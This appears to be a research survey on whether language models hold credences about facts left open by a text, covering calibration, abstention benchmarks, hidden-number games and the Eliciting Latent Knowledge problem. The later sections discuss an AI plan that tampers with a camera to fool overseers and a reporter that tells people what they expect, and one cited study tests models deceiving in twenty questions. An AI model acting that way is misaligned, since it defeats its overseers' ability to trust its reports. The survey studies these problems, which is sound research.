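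Reasoning explains some of the remaining differences. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated the loss due to a wrong stated probability from the loss due to not acting on that probability. They gave models tables of past cases, built so that the correct probability for a new case was known. On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning made no errors that incurred a loss at any threshold. Without reasoning, it lost a good deal by choosing actions that didn't fit its stated probabilities. Even when Sun and colleagues supplied the probability, it chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

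Okcu and colleagues likewise found that the model's moves in the maze matched the beliefs decoded by a probe more closely after reasoning than before. This evidence is weaker because, before reasoning, their estimate of what the model valued predicted only 29% of its moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The model could also see the whole maze, so much of the "uncertainty" in the decoded beliefs probably came from the probe.

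Sun and colleagues then trained models on the two abilities separately. Training a model to state accurate probabilities did not necessarily improve its decisions, and training it to decide well improved its decisions but not its stated probabilities. A model that always opens the right locker might therefore have learned a rule for opening lockers, with no credence that it could report or use for anything else.

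### How well calibrated current models are

Even a degree of belief that predicts all of a model's choices can be wrong about the world. Kadavath and colleagues published an early study of this question in language models in 2022. According to *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), they found that models could predict fairly well whether they knew an answer, but less well on unfamiliar tasks.

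Most later work reports the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured it for next-token probabilities on multiple-choice questions, before and after the training that turns a model into a chatbot:

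| Model | Pre-trained only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The error rose by about 0.16 on average, mostly because of the training itself and only slightly because of the chat format, even though accuracy improved. The error was even larger for stated percentages. When the researchers asked about each of the four options separately, the chat version of Qwen3 (30B) had an error of 0.68. Only one option in four is right, so an error that large is possible only if the percentages for the four options add up to at least 170% on average, which makes them incoherent as well as badly calibrated.

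Models also stated, on average, 18 percentage points more confidence in an answer that appeared as their own than in the same answer from a user. Who wrote an answer is little evidence of whether it is correct, so the stated confidence measures something besides the model's credence in the claim.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar pattern for sampled answers. They asked each question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered briefly or in a sentence. Chat training and writing out reasoning before the answer each disrupted this calibration.

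Nakkiran and colleagues also suggest why pre-training produces calibration. If a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to certain questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could predict text better by lowering that probability, and pre-training should make such an easy improvement. This explanation applies only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. Keeling and Street saw no positive reason to expect the share of sampled answers to match a credence. Nakkiran and colleagues give a reason to expect that share to match how often the answer is right, which is a different claim but makes the share more useful.

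Most figures for the newest closed models concern stated confidence, and they vary widely. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports median errors of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in almost all its answers. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. On 300 questions about future events in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), errors ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning.

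Calibration depends heavily on the questions, so these numbers do not give a ranking. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 somewhat older models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Developers rarely publish calibration results that would help with comparisons. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found none in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model releases.

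Whether a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities depends on how researchers measure the token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average token score was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. This change reversed which measure was better calibrated in 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set.

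### Calibration without a fact to check

All of these scores need a label that marks each answer as right or wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came close to the parcel problem with questions that a model has almost no way to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best of the 15 models reported 25% confidence, the chance of guessing one of four options, although they were right more often than that. *ConfidenceBench* could show this underconfidence only because its questions had correct answers. The 25% might express equal credence in four colours, or it might be how a model reports "undetermined" when the format requires a number.

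For an invented case, such as the parcel, a researcher can score calibration only by drawing the case from a known distribution. Michael and colleagues did this with a test called LifeEval. A model receives only a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the correct probability, so the person need not be real. Models trained to reason had an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. When the guess had to be within one year, models stated an average probability of 34%, but the true probability was about 10%.

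A researcher could do the same with parcels by stating that the clerk puts 70%, 20% and 10% of them in the three lockers, or by listing enough past parcels for the model to work out these shares. An answer of 70% for locker 1 would then be right and 95% would be overconfident, even though no parcel exists. The original text doesn't give the shares, so neither answer can be scored.

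## What models do when the text does not contain the answer

Even when nobody can score a model's stated percentage for locker 1, we can observe how it responds to the question. It can abstain ("The text doesn't say"), ask for information ("Is there a number on the receipt?"), guess ("Locker 1") or hedge ("It may be in locker 1"). Suppose the text adds that the clerk puts 70%, 20% and 10% of parcels in the three lockers. The readings then predict:

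| Response | Three-valued | Supervaluational | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining | whenever the tables give "undetermined", even for "in 1, 2 or 3" | only when completions disagree | when no answer is likely enough to be worth the risk |
| Asking | about anything undetermined | about a fact that would make the remaining completions agree | about the fact that should reduce uncertainty most |
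| Guessing, if forced | no favourite | no favourite | locker 1 |
| Hedging | "It may be in 1", but also "It may be in none of them" | "It may be in 1" and "It must be in 1, 2 or 3" | "It's probably in 1" |

A refusal to say whether the parcel is in locker 1 fits all three readings. Asking whether at least one locker is occupied would single out a model that uses Kleene's tables. To separate the other two readings, a researcher can vary the penalty for a wrong answer, as Wang and colleagues did. Under their scoring, a model with a credence of 0.7 in locker 1 should name it when the penalty is 2 and decline to answer when it is 3. A model that only records the location as undetermined has no reason to change its response when the penalty rises from 2 to 3.

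Published studies rarely ask such follow-up questions. Most of them count how often models decline.

### Questions with a missing fact

For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They made some of the mathematics and science questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, and almost never on a set of medical cases with missing patient details. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones.

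These rates cannot distinguish between the readings, because the benchmark counts caveats and partial answers as abstentions. "Probably locker 1, but the text doesn't say" would count the same as "I don't know". Another language model labeled the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether models can identify what to ask when a problem lacks one fact needed to solve it. The model has to pick the question that would supply that fact from a list. The best models picked correctly more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but none of them got much beyond 50% on logic puzzles or on planning problems with stacks of blocks. Difficulty solving the puzzles does not fully explain the low scores on logic, because accuracy at choosing the question barely changed when the researchers kept only the puzzles that a model could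 solve with the fact restored.

In a separate test, models could answer "not sure". That was the correct answer for about 42% of the planning problems, but GPT-4o gave it in 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%.

Some of the planning problems are close to a direct test of the supervaluational reading. The text leaves a block's position open, but the shortest plan is the same wherever the block is, so the right choice is "No questions needed". A model that treated every open fact as a reason to ask would get these problems wrong. However, the main accuracy figures combine them with problems that do need a question.

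### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two models trained to reason abstained from answering 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention rate stayed flat or fell. Uncertainty often appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer.

Newer studies find the same pattern. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to versions trained only to follow instructions. The prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the other versions were better at abstaining. When a fact was missing, the reasoning models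 identified the gap within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning.

The reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in the study, but the comparison favours the people. They saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out unprompted that a question had no definite answer.

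In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often models notice missing information and how often they abstain. The models they tested, both open and closed, abstained on only 19% to 41% of underspecified questions. One of them, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, mentioned the missing information in 53% of its reasoning passages but abstained on 21% of the questions, so it usually answered even when it had written that something was missing. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain.

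In the parcel example, such a model would write "the text doesn't say which locker", assume locker 1 and reply "Locker 1". An observer who saw only the reply would credit the model with a belief that its reasoning contradicts. Most of these detailed results come from small or mid-sized open models, so the rates may be quite different for the strongest current models.

### "Unknown", "may" and "has to"

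Models abstain far more readily when the prompt offers a suitable answer and it is obvious that information is missing. In an early example, now of historical interest, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked models whether statements such as "her boss has two pets" were true, false or unknown, without saying who "her" referred to (*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*). GPT-4 chose "unknown" for all 110 statements and GPT-4o for all but one. Both also classified nearly all of a set of common facts and falsehoods correctly, so they were not just choosing "unknown" every time.

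This result shows that GPT-4 could recognise an open statement. The result doesn't favour the three-valued reading, even though the prompt offered three values, because a model with a credence of 0.3 that the boss has two pets would also choose "unknown". Neither "true" nor "false" would be a safe answer for it.

Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, had eight open models choose between "may" and "has to" in stories about toys, people and places. One story closely resembles the parcel text. A toy is in a red, green or blue box. If it is not in the red box, it "may" be in the blue one. If it is in neither the red nor the green box, it "has to" be in the blue one. "May" fits a statement that is true in some completions but not all, and "has to" fits one that is true in all of them. The table gives results for four of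 the models. A pair counts as correct only if the model chose the right expression in both versions of a story.

| Model | Single choices correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 (7B) | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 55.2% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 95.3% | 90.7% |

With only two options, a model that gets exactly one version right must have chosen the same expression for both. Judging by the figures, Qwen2 (7B) did this in about 98% of pairs, so its choices hardly depended on how many boxes were left. Qwen2.5 (72B) did so in about 9%. Across the models, accuracy was higher when "has to" was right, so they overstated the evidence more often than they understated it.

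The larger models' results are evidence against the hypothesis that they only mark each simple statement as true, false or undetermined and then apply Kleene's tables. The text never states that the toy is in the blue box, so a model that worked this way would leave that statement undetermined even after the other two boxes were ruled out. The results do not distinguish the supervaluational reading from the probabilistic one, because "may" fits any credence between 0 and 1. Offering "probably" as a third option, in stories that made one box more likely, would help distinguish them.

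### Listing the completions

Some methods for measuring a model's uncertainty build the completions explicitly. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023), Hou and colleagues have a model write several clarified versions of a question and then answer each one. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0 bits when one answer is certain and 1 bit when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged answers then splits into two parts:

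total uncertainty = average uncertainty within versions + disagreement between versions.

In the table, the versions have equal weights in the top two rows. In the bottom row, the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Question | Chance of "yes" in each version | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the lockers "next to the bank" near water? | 0.9 (riverside), 0.1 (branch office) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
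| Did the sender's village have a post office in 1950? | 0.5 (own building), 0.5 (counter in a shop) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Is the parcel dry? | 0.5 (locker 1), 0.9 (locker 2), 1 (locker 3) | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |

For the question about water, the model should ask which bank the user means. For the question about the village, asking for clarification would not help because the model doesn't know the answer to either version. Learning which locker holds the parcel would remove, on average, only 0.16 bits of uncertainty about whether it is dry.

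*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures only total uncertainty. A researcher samples many answers to the original question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. For example, if ten answers to "Which locker is it in?" consist of four "Locker 1", three "The first one", two "Locker 2" and one "Locker 3", counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the first two wordings gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which reduces the entropy to 1.16 bits. Grouping removes variation in wording, but the result doesn't show whether the text is unclear or the model lacks the knowledge. If the answers to the questions about water and the village were each half "yes" and half "no", the entropy would be 1 bit in both cases.

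Abstentions also make entropy harder to interpret. If all ten answers are "The text doesn't say", they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had named locker 1 ten times. Low entropy therefore shows that the answers agree, but not that the model regards the matter as settled.

Clarification is closer to the supervaluational reading, because a claim that the model affirms with certainty in every version is true in all the completions it listed. But the list may be incomplete. If no version takes "bank" to mean a riverside, the method will find no disagreement about the word. It therefore shows what follows from the versions the model listed when prompted, which may not be the ones it relies on when it answers directly.

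### Hidden objects and numbers

In the parcel example, the open fact concerns the world, but it can also be a choice the model has supposedly made. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) discusses the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers several questions, and names the object when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers, which a player who had really picked an object could not do.

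Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot keeps a set of candidate objects open, narrows it with each answer, and never commits to one. This set resembles a set of completions, and the account is a good description of a chatbot that plays well. They offer it as a description of behaviour, though, and take no position on whether the model represents the candidates internally.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and inserted a reply in which the model confirmed that it had. They then asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times per number, each time in a separate conversation, and added up the share of "yes" answers for each number. If a model picks a number and answers honestly, the shares must add up to 1, even if it picks 7 most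 of the time. For eleven of the models, the total was below 0.05 because they almost always answered "no".

A total far from 1 is a problem for the probabilistic reading. Credences in the ten numbers, like those in the three lockers, must add up to 1, so the shares of "yes" answers must too if the chance of "yes" matches the credence. Such a total is also a problem for the supervaluational reading, on which a model should answer "It isn't 3" only if no remaining completion has 3. If it answers this way for all ten numbers, no completion remains, although the number is supposed to be one of the ten. Answering "yes" to several numbers is also a problem, since at most one of them can be the number.

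Both readings can be defended. The prompt demanded "yes" or "no", so a model that regarded each number as undetermined could not say so. A model with a credence of 0.1 in each number might also answer "no" every time, because that is its best guess. Huang and colleagues suggest that models respond to the low chance that any one guess is right.

The best-guess defence fails for smaller ranges. These are the totals for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o:

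| Numbers to choose from | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total share of "yes" | 0 | 2.18 | 1.60 | 1.09 | 0.08 | 0.005 |

At most one of several exclusive options can have a credence above one half, so best guesses cannot add up to a total of 2.18. With two numbers, a model that always denied both would need a credence of exactly one half in each. The results for small ranges are therefore better evidence of incoherence than the many totals near zero for ten numbers, though the small-range results come from one older model.

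A total near 1 doesn't show that a model has picked a number, either. With little randomness in sampling, the same version of GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 about 90% of the time and to 6 about 9%, for a total of 0.985. A habit of favouring 7 would be enough to produce that total.

Huang and colleagues also asked models to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o completed only 13.5% of games without contradicting itself, which the researchers attribute to the lack of a stored object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still completed only 27.5% without a contradiction, so most of the failures must have some other cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons.

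*Lying to Win* (2026) describes a similar test for twenty questions. Once three to five objects still fit a model's answers, the researchers copy the whole conversation and ask about a different object in each copy. They count it as deception if the model denies all of them. But a model that has not picked an object can also deny all of them by chance. If it treats *k* objects as equally likely and says "yes" to each with probability 1/*k*, it will deny them all with probability (1 − 1/*k*)^*k*, which is 30% for three objects and 33% for five. Its credences are coherent and it has no secret to lie about, although it would mislead the user by claiming to have picked an object. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating the test and adding up the shares of "yes" answers.

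Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, played five number-guessing games against ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026. ChatGPT had to choose a five-digit number and report how many digits of each guess were right. It claimed to have a number every time but contradicted itself in all five games, and the first contradiction in each came between the fourth and seventh turns. Five games is a small sample, and errors in comparing digits could also have caused contradictions.

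Their explanation is that a standard chat has nowhere to store the secret. The model's stored calculations depend only on the tokens so far, so they don't record a random choice that it never wrote down. Hidden reasoning could hold the number, but only if the model writes it there and the system keeps that reasoning between turns. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes an exchange in which a model writes that it had stored no secret word and was choosing words to fit the blanks.

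Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that has no secret number but answers each guess as if it had just drawn one at random from those consistent with its earlier answers. Games against this host took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real secret number. A host can therefore be perfectly consistent without having picked a number.

None of this is strong evidence against beliefs about the parcel. The parcel text stays in the conversation, so the model can consult it at every turn, whereas it can't consult a number that was never written down. But a researcher could still use the method of adding up "yes" answers by asking about lockers 1, 2 and 3 in separate conversations, allowing "cannot tell" as an answer, and checking whether the model denies all three.

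### Abstention as a trained policy

A model may say "I don't know" because of what it has recorded about the question or because training rewarded the phrase. *AbstentionBench* provides evidence of the effect of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Training on example conversations and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question but made it worse when context was missing. A later stage, which rewarded answers that could be verified as correct, reduced abstention.

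The reward that Gu and colleagues used shows how the same belief can lead to different behaviour. It gives 1 point for abstaining on an underspecified question and 1 for a correct answer to an answerable one, takes away 1 for abstaining on an answerable question, and gives 0 otherwise. Suppose a model has a credence *p* that a question is underspecified, and would be right with probability *q* if it is answerable. Abstaining has an expected reward of 2*p* − 1 and answering one of (1 − *p*)*q*, so abstaining is better when

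*p* > (1 + *q*)/(2 + *q*).

For *q* = 0.9, the threshold is about 66%. Without the penalty for needless abstention, it would be *q*/(1 + *q*), or about 47%. If only correct answers earned points, abstaining would never score better than answering. A model that is 60% sure that the parcel text leaves the answer open should therefore abstain only under the second scheme.

In practice, rewards and prompts changed the rates a great deal. The table shows how often two models mentioned the missing information in their reasoning, and how often they abstained:

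| Version | DeepSeek-R1-Distill (14B): noticed | abstained | Qwen3-30B-Thinking: noticed | abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3% | 18.6% | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| Prompt to check the information first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| Trained with the reward above | 64.7% | 52.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Trained to judge answerability before solving | 88.7% | 88.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

The prompt alone had about as much effect as training with the reward, even though it did not specify what was missing from any particular question. The original models' low rates therefore largely reflect their default behaviour rather than their ability to recognise missing information. The "noticed" figures are also an imperfect measure of belief, since a model that follows an instruction to look for gaps will write about them more often.

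Training can also make models decline answerable questions. After learning to judge answerability first, the two models answered 92% and 95% of the well-specified questions, down from 100%. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a different reward, which penalises models for continuing to reason after they have worked out whether information is missing. It raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer.

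To separate policy from belief, researchers could compare which questions a model abstains on, as well as how many. If a new reward only moves the threshold for abstaining, the questions should keep the same order when ranked by how inclined the model is to abstain. A change in that order would suggest that training had altered what the model recognises, or had taught it to respond to a surface feature, such as a lack of context.

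## Why the choice of reading matters for eliciting latent knowledge

A new reward can make a model abstain more often without changing what the model has recorded. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study a similar gap between what a model has recorded and what it answers, in a case where people can't check the answers. They look for a way to train a model to state its latent knowledge, which is information that it uses in its predictions but does not state.

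### The vault and the two reporters

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery with the help of a predictor, a model that predicts from camera footage and a proposed plan what the camera will show next. The system searches many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. But a plan can also produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the trick into account, so information about the trick must be somewhere in its internal state.

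A reporter is a component trained to answer questions from that state, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator finds whatever in the predictor's state corresponds to the diamond and reports that. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. When people can tell what happened, the two give the same answers. When a plan fools the camera undetectably, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. If the training labels contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

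Christiano and colleagues test proposals on an imagined predictor that computes probabilities over a network of linked variables. This predictor has something like credences by construction, so the three readings differ in what a reporter should say when the probabilities leave a matter open, not in how they describe the predictor.

### One sampled world at a time

An appendix describes a more concrete design, in which the predictor uses the early footage and the plan to compute a probability distribution over *z*, a list of numbers that describes the situation behind the video. Another part of the model generates the later footage from *z*. The reporter receives a single *z* sampled from the distribution, not the distribution itself, and answers the question "in the world described by z".

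Each sample therefore serves as a completion. If the predictor gave the three lockers weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, about 70% of the samples would put the parcel in locker 1, and the reporter would say "locker 1" without hedging for each of those. To find out how likely locker 1 is, we would draw many samples and count the answers, which is the weighted version of the supervaluational reading. Christiano and colleagues' code for consistency tests does this by sampling states repeatedly, asking the reporter which value on a list best describes some quantity, and turning the counts into probabilities.

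Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible history of the grid. People see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that moves diagonally. Every question asks for the probability that a particular object is in a given place at a given time. The intended translator converts the object into its pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of all histories with that pattern in that place at that time. If three histories remain, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the pattern appears in the first and third, the answer is 0.8.

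Reporting probabilities doesn't make a reporter honest. The human simulator in this example also reports a probability, but it is the one a person would reach from the cell counts.

The sampling scheme may also leave open facts that make no difference to the video, because training shapes *z* to help generate the video. Suppose the diamond is in a closed box that would look the same if it were empty. A sampled *z* might describe the box but not its contents. The reporter would still have to answer, so the percentage calculated from its answers would reflect the reporter's tendencies more than anything the predictor had recorded.

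### What the problem statement assumes

People in this design ask only questions that they think have an unambiguous answer. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, explained in the comments under its announcement that the state of the world should always settle the question, even if no person could find out what that state is. In the terms used here, the facts may be open, but each completion must make the statement true or false. In another reply, ARC conceded that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but argued that it did not yet need one because existing methods already failed on clear cases.

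The formal goal is also lenient. A reporter succeeds if it never gives an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. Christiano and colleagues list signs of such knowledge, including that the two answers are very different, that the question concerns something real, and that the predictor's success depends on the matter in question. This standard works well for a predictor that relies on the diamond being gone. But a predictor that gives the diamond a 0.60 chance of being safe doesn't know that "safe" is wrong or that "stolen" is wrong, so either answer could meet the standard, as could "undetermined".

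Christiano and colleagues think a system may not need correct answers in ambiguous cases. They argue that if it has become unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so we can reject the plan. This argument is plausible when it's unclear how a concept applies, but not when the facts are unknown. Nearly every good plan has some chance of failing, so we can't reject a plan just because its outcome is uncertain.

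### Two plans with different risks

Suppose the predictor gives plan A a 0.999 chance of keeping the diamond safe and plan B a 0.60 chance. Under each plan, the diamond is safe in some completions and not in others.

| Reporter | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued | undetermined | undetermined |
| Supervaluational | undetermined | undetermined |
| Probabilistic | 99.9% safe | 60% safe |

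Over a thousand uses, plan A would lose about one diamond and plan B about 400. An operator using either of the reporters that output "undetermined" can't tell the plans apart. If the operator accepts only plans reported as safe, the system will do almost nothing. If the operator accepts every plan not reported as unsafe, they will accept both plans, as well as a plan with one chance in a thousand of working.

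A supervaluational reporter could instead call a plan safe when the possibilities in which the diamond is safe carry at least 99% of the total weight. Of the two plans, only plan A would pass. But the reporter needs the probabilities to apply this rule and then discards most of the information in them, so it would give the same answer about plan B as about a plan with a 0.98 chance of keeping the diamond safe.

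The sampling scheme can recover the difference, but it needs more than one sample per plan. With one sample each, the reporter will call both plans "safe" about 60% of the time. With ten samples each, plan A gets ten "safe" answers 99% of the time and plan B only 0.6% of the time. Ten samples are enough to compare two plans, but the vault's system searches over many. Among a thousand plans like plan B, about six would get ten "safe" answers by luck, and a search for perfect scores would select them. The system should therefore draw fresh samples for the plans that look best.

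### A diamond ground to dust

In another case, a plan grinds the diamond to dust inside the vault and leaves every grain on the pedestal. The predictor assigns all its probability to this outcome, so no fact is open. It is still unclear whether the diamond is in the vault, because "the diamond" could mean the material or the intact stone.

Suppose we give the first meaning a weight of 0.6 and the second a weight of 0.4, and combine them into one number:

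| Plan | Material in the vault | Intact stone in the vault | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Grinding | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The combined number makes grinding look as good as plan B, although plan B usually keeps the stone intact and grinding never does. A reader might also conclude from it that more information would help in both cases. A guard who looked at the pedestal after plan B could find out whether the diamond was there, but looking at the dust after grinding would not settle what the word means.

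The supervaluational reading gives a better answer here. If each meaning counts as a completion, "the diamond is in the vault" is undetermined, "the material is in the vault" is supertrue, and "an intact stone is in the vault" is superfalse. The best report combines the two readings by giving each meaning its own probability, as in the middle columns of the table.

Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside. One of their examples is a thief who replaces a diamond's atoms one by one over many years, which they call a non-central case of robbery. They suggest asking why things look the way they do. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. An operator could similarly ask whether anything has happened to the stone, and for the grinding plan the answer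 is clearly yes.

They treat failed concepts similarly. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. On a strict three-valued reading, "there was miasma at the party" might be neither true nor false, since miasma does not exist. Christiano and colleagues would lean towards "yes" if an infection caused the illness and "no" if a poisoner did, because in the first case something real produces the pattern that these people call miasma. However, Christiano and colleagues would not count a wrong answer here as a clear failure.

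Asking about causes helps only if the operator thinks of the right question. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments on ARC's announcement that the details of how people define "the same diamond" will cause trouble if anything is searching for cases where those details matter. The vault's system does search, and it would favour a plan like grinding if the reporter scored it highly. The operator should therefore count an unclear meaning against a plan, but count an uncertain outcome only in proportion to its probability. The operator can't apply this rule if both cases are reported as "undetermined".

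### Labels exist only for settled cases

To avoid training on mistakes, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. The labels then cover only settled cases. Four reporters could get a perfect score on them and still give different answers about plan B: "safe" (the likelier answer), "undetermined", "60%", and whatever a person would conclude from the video.

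The sampling design avoids part of this problem by turning each open case into many settled ones. The reporter only has to answer about one sampled world at a time, as it was trained to do. But the training samples came from situations that people understood, and the samples for a sophisticated new plan may look quite different.

People could also label unclear cases "undetermined", but they can only judge what is unclear to them. Suppose the predictor has recorded a theft that left no visible trace. A careful person couldn't tell whether anything was stolen, so they would label the case "undetermined". The human simulator also outputs "undetermined", while the direct translator outputs "stolen". Training on that label would reward the human simulator and penalise the honest answer.

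Building cases with known chances would be better. For example, engineers could fit the vault with a lock that opens only if a die lands on six, and ask about the diamond before the roll. If an open lock always leads to theft, the right answer is a 5/6 chance of safety. This teaches a reporter to express uncertainty as a probability, but the human simulator would learn to do the same, since people know the chances too.

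### Withholding behind "undetermined"

Suppose the predictor gives a 0.98 chance that a plan tampers with the camera, and the reporter says that tampering is "undetermined". On the supervaluational reading, this report is correct because some completions contain no tampering. On the three-valued reading, it is also correct, provided the predictor has not marked the statement as true. The reporter has withheld information only on the probabilistic reading. The choice of reading therefore affects both how the report is worded and what counts as a failure to report latent knowledge.

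Training can encourage a reporter to withhold answers by saying "undetermined". If false answers lose points and "undetermined" never does, a reporter that always says "undetermined" gets a perfect score. Penalising "undetermined" in settled cases would stop the reporter from always saying it, but the reporter could still say it whenever people were unlikely to know the answer.

The Brier score rewards a reporter for being specific about open facts as well. If we treat "undetermined" as 50%, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens. A reporter that states the predictor's probability has an expected error of about 0.001 on plan A and 0.24 on plan B. Saying "undetermined" instead would raise its expected error by about 0.249 on plan A but only 0.01 on plan B, where that answer withholds less information.

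However, computing the Brier score requires finding out what happened to the diamond. Suppose a plan has a 0.60 chance of keeping it safe and a 0.39 chance of losing it without anyone noticing. Training on human labels then rewards a report of 99%, the chance that people will label the diamond safe. The Brier score discourages vague reports, but it still rewards a model for simulating people when people supply the labels.

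### A test that needs probabilities

Christiano and colleagues also propose a test that could distinguish the two reporters. The test uses an action that looks harmless, such as repeatedly reading one place in memory, but often corrupts the camera. For plans with this action, the predictor gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence of the diamond a 1% chance. The camera will therefore show a safe diamond about half the time. People don't know what the action does, and when they see such a video, they consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely.

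| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond safe | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of both if they were independent | about 0.5% | about 6% |
| Reported chance of both | about 0.5% | 0.5% |

The human simulator treats tampering and safety as competing explanations of the video, so it reports that they almost never occur together. The direct translator reports no such connection, because the two are unrelated in the predictor's state. Training could penalise these suspicious negative correlations.

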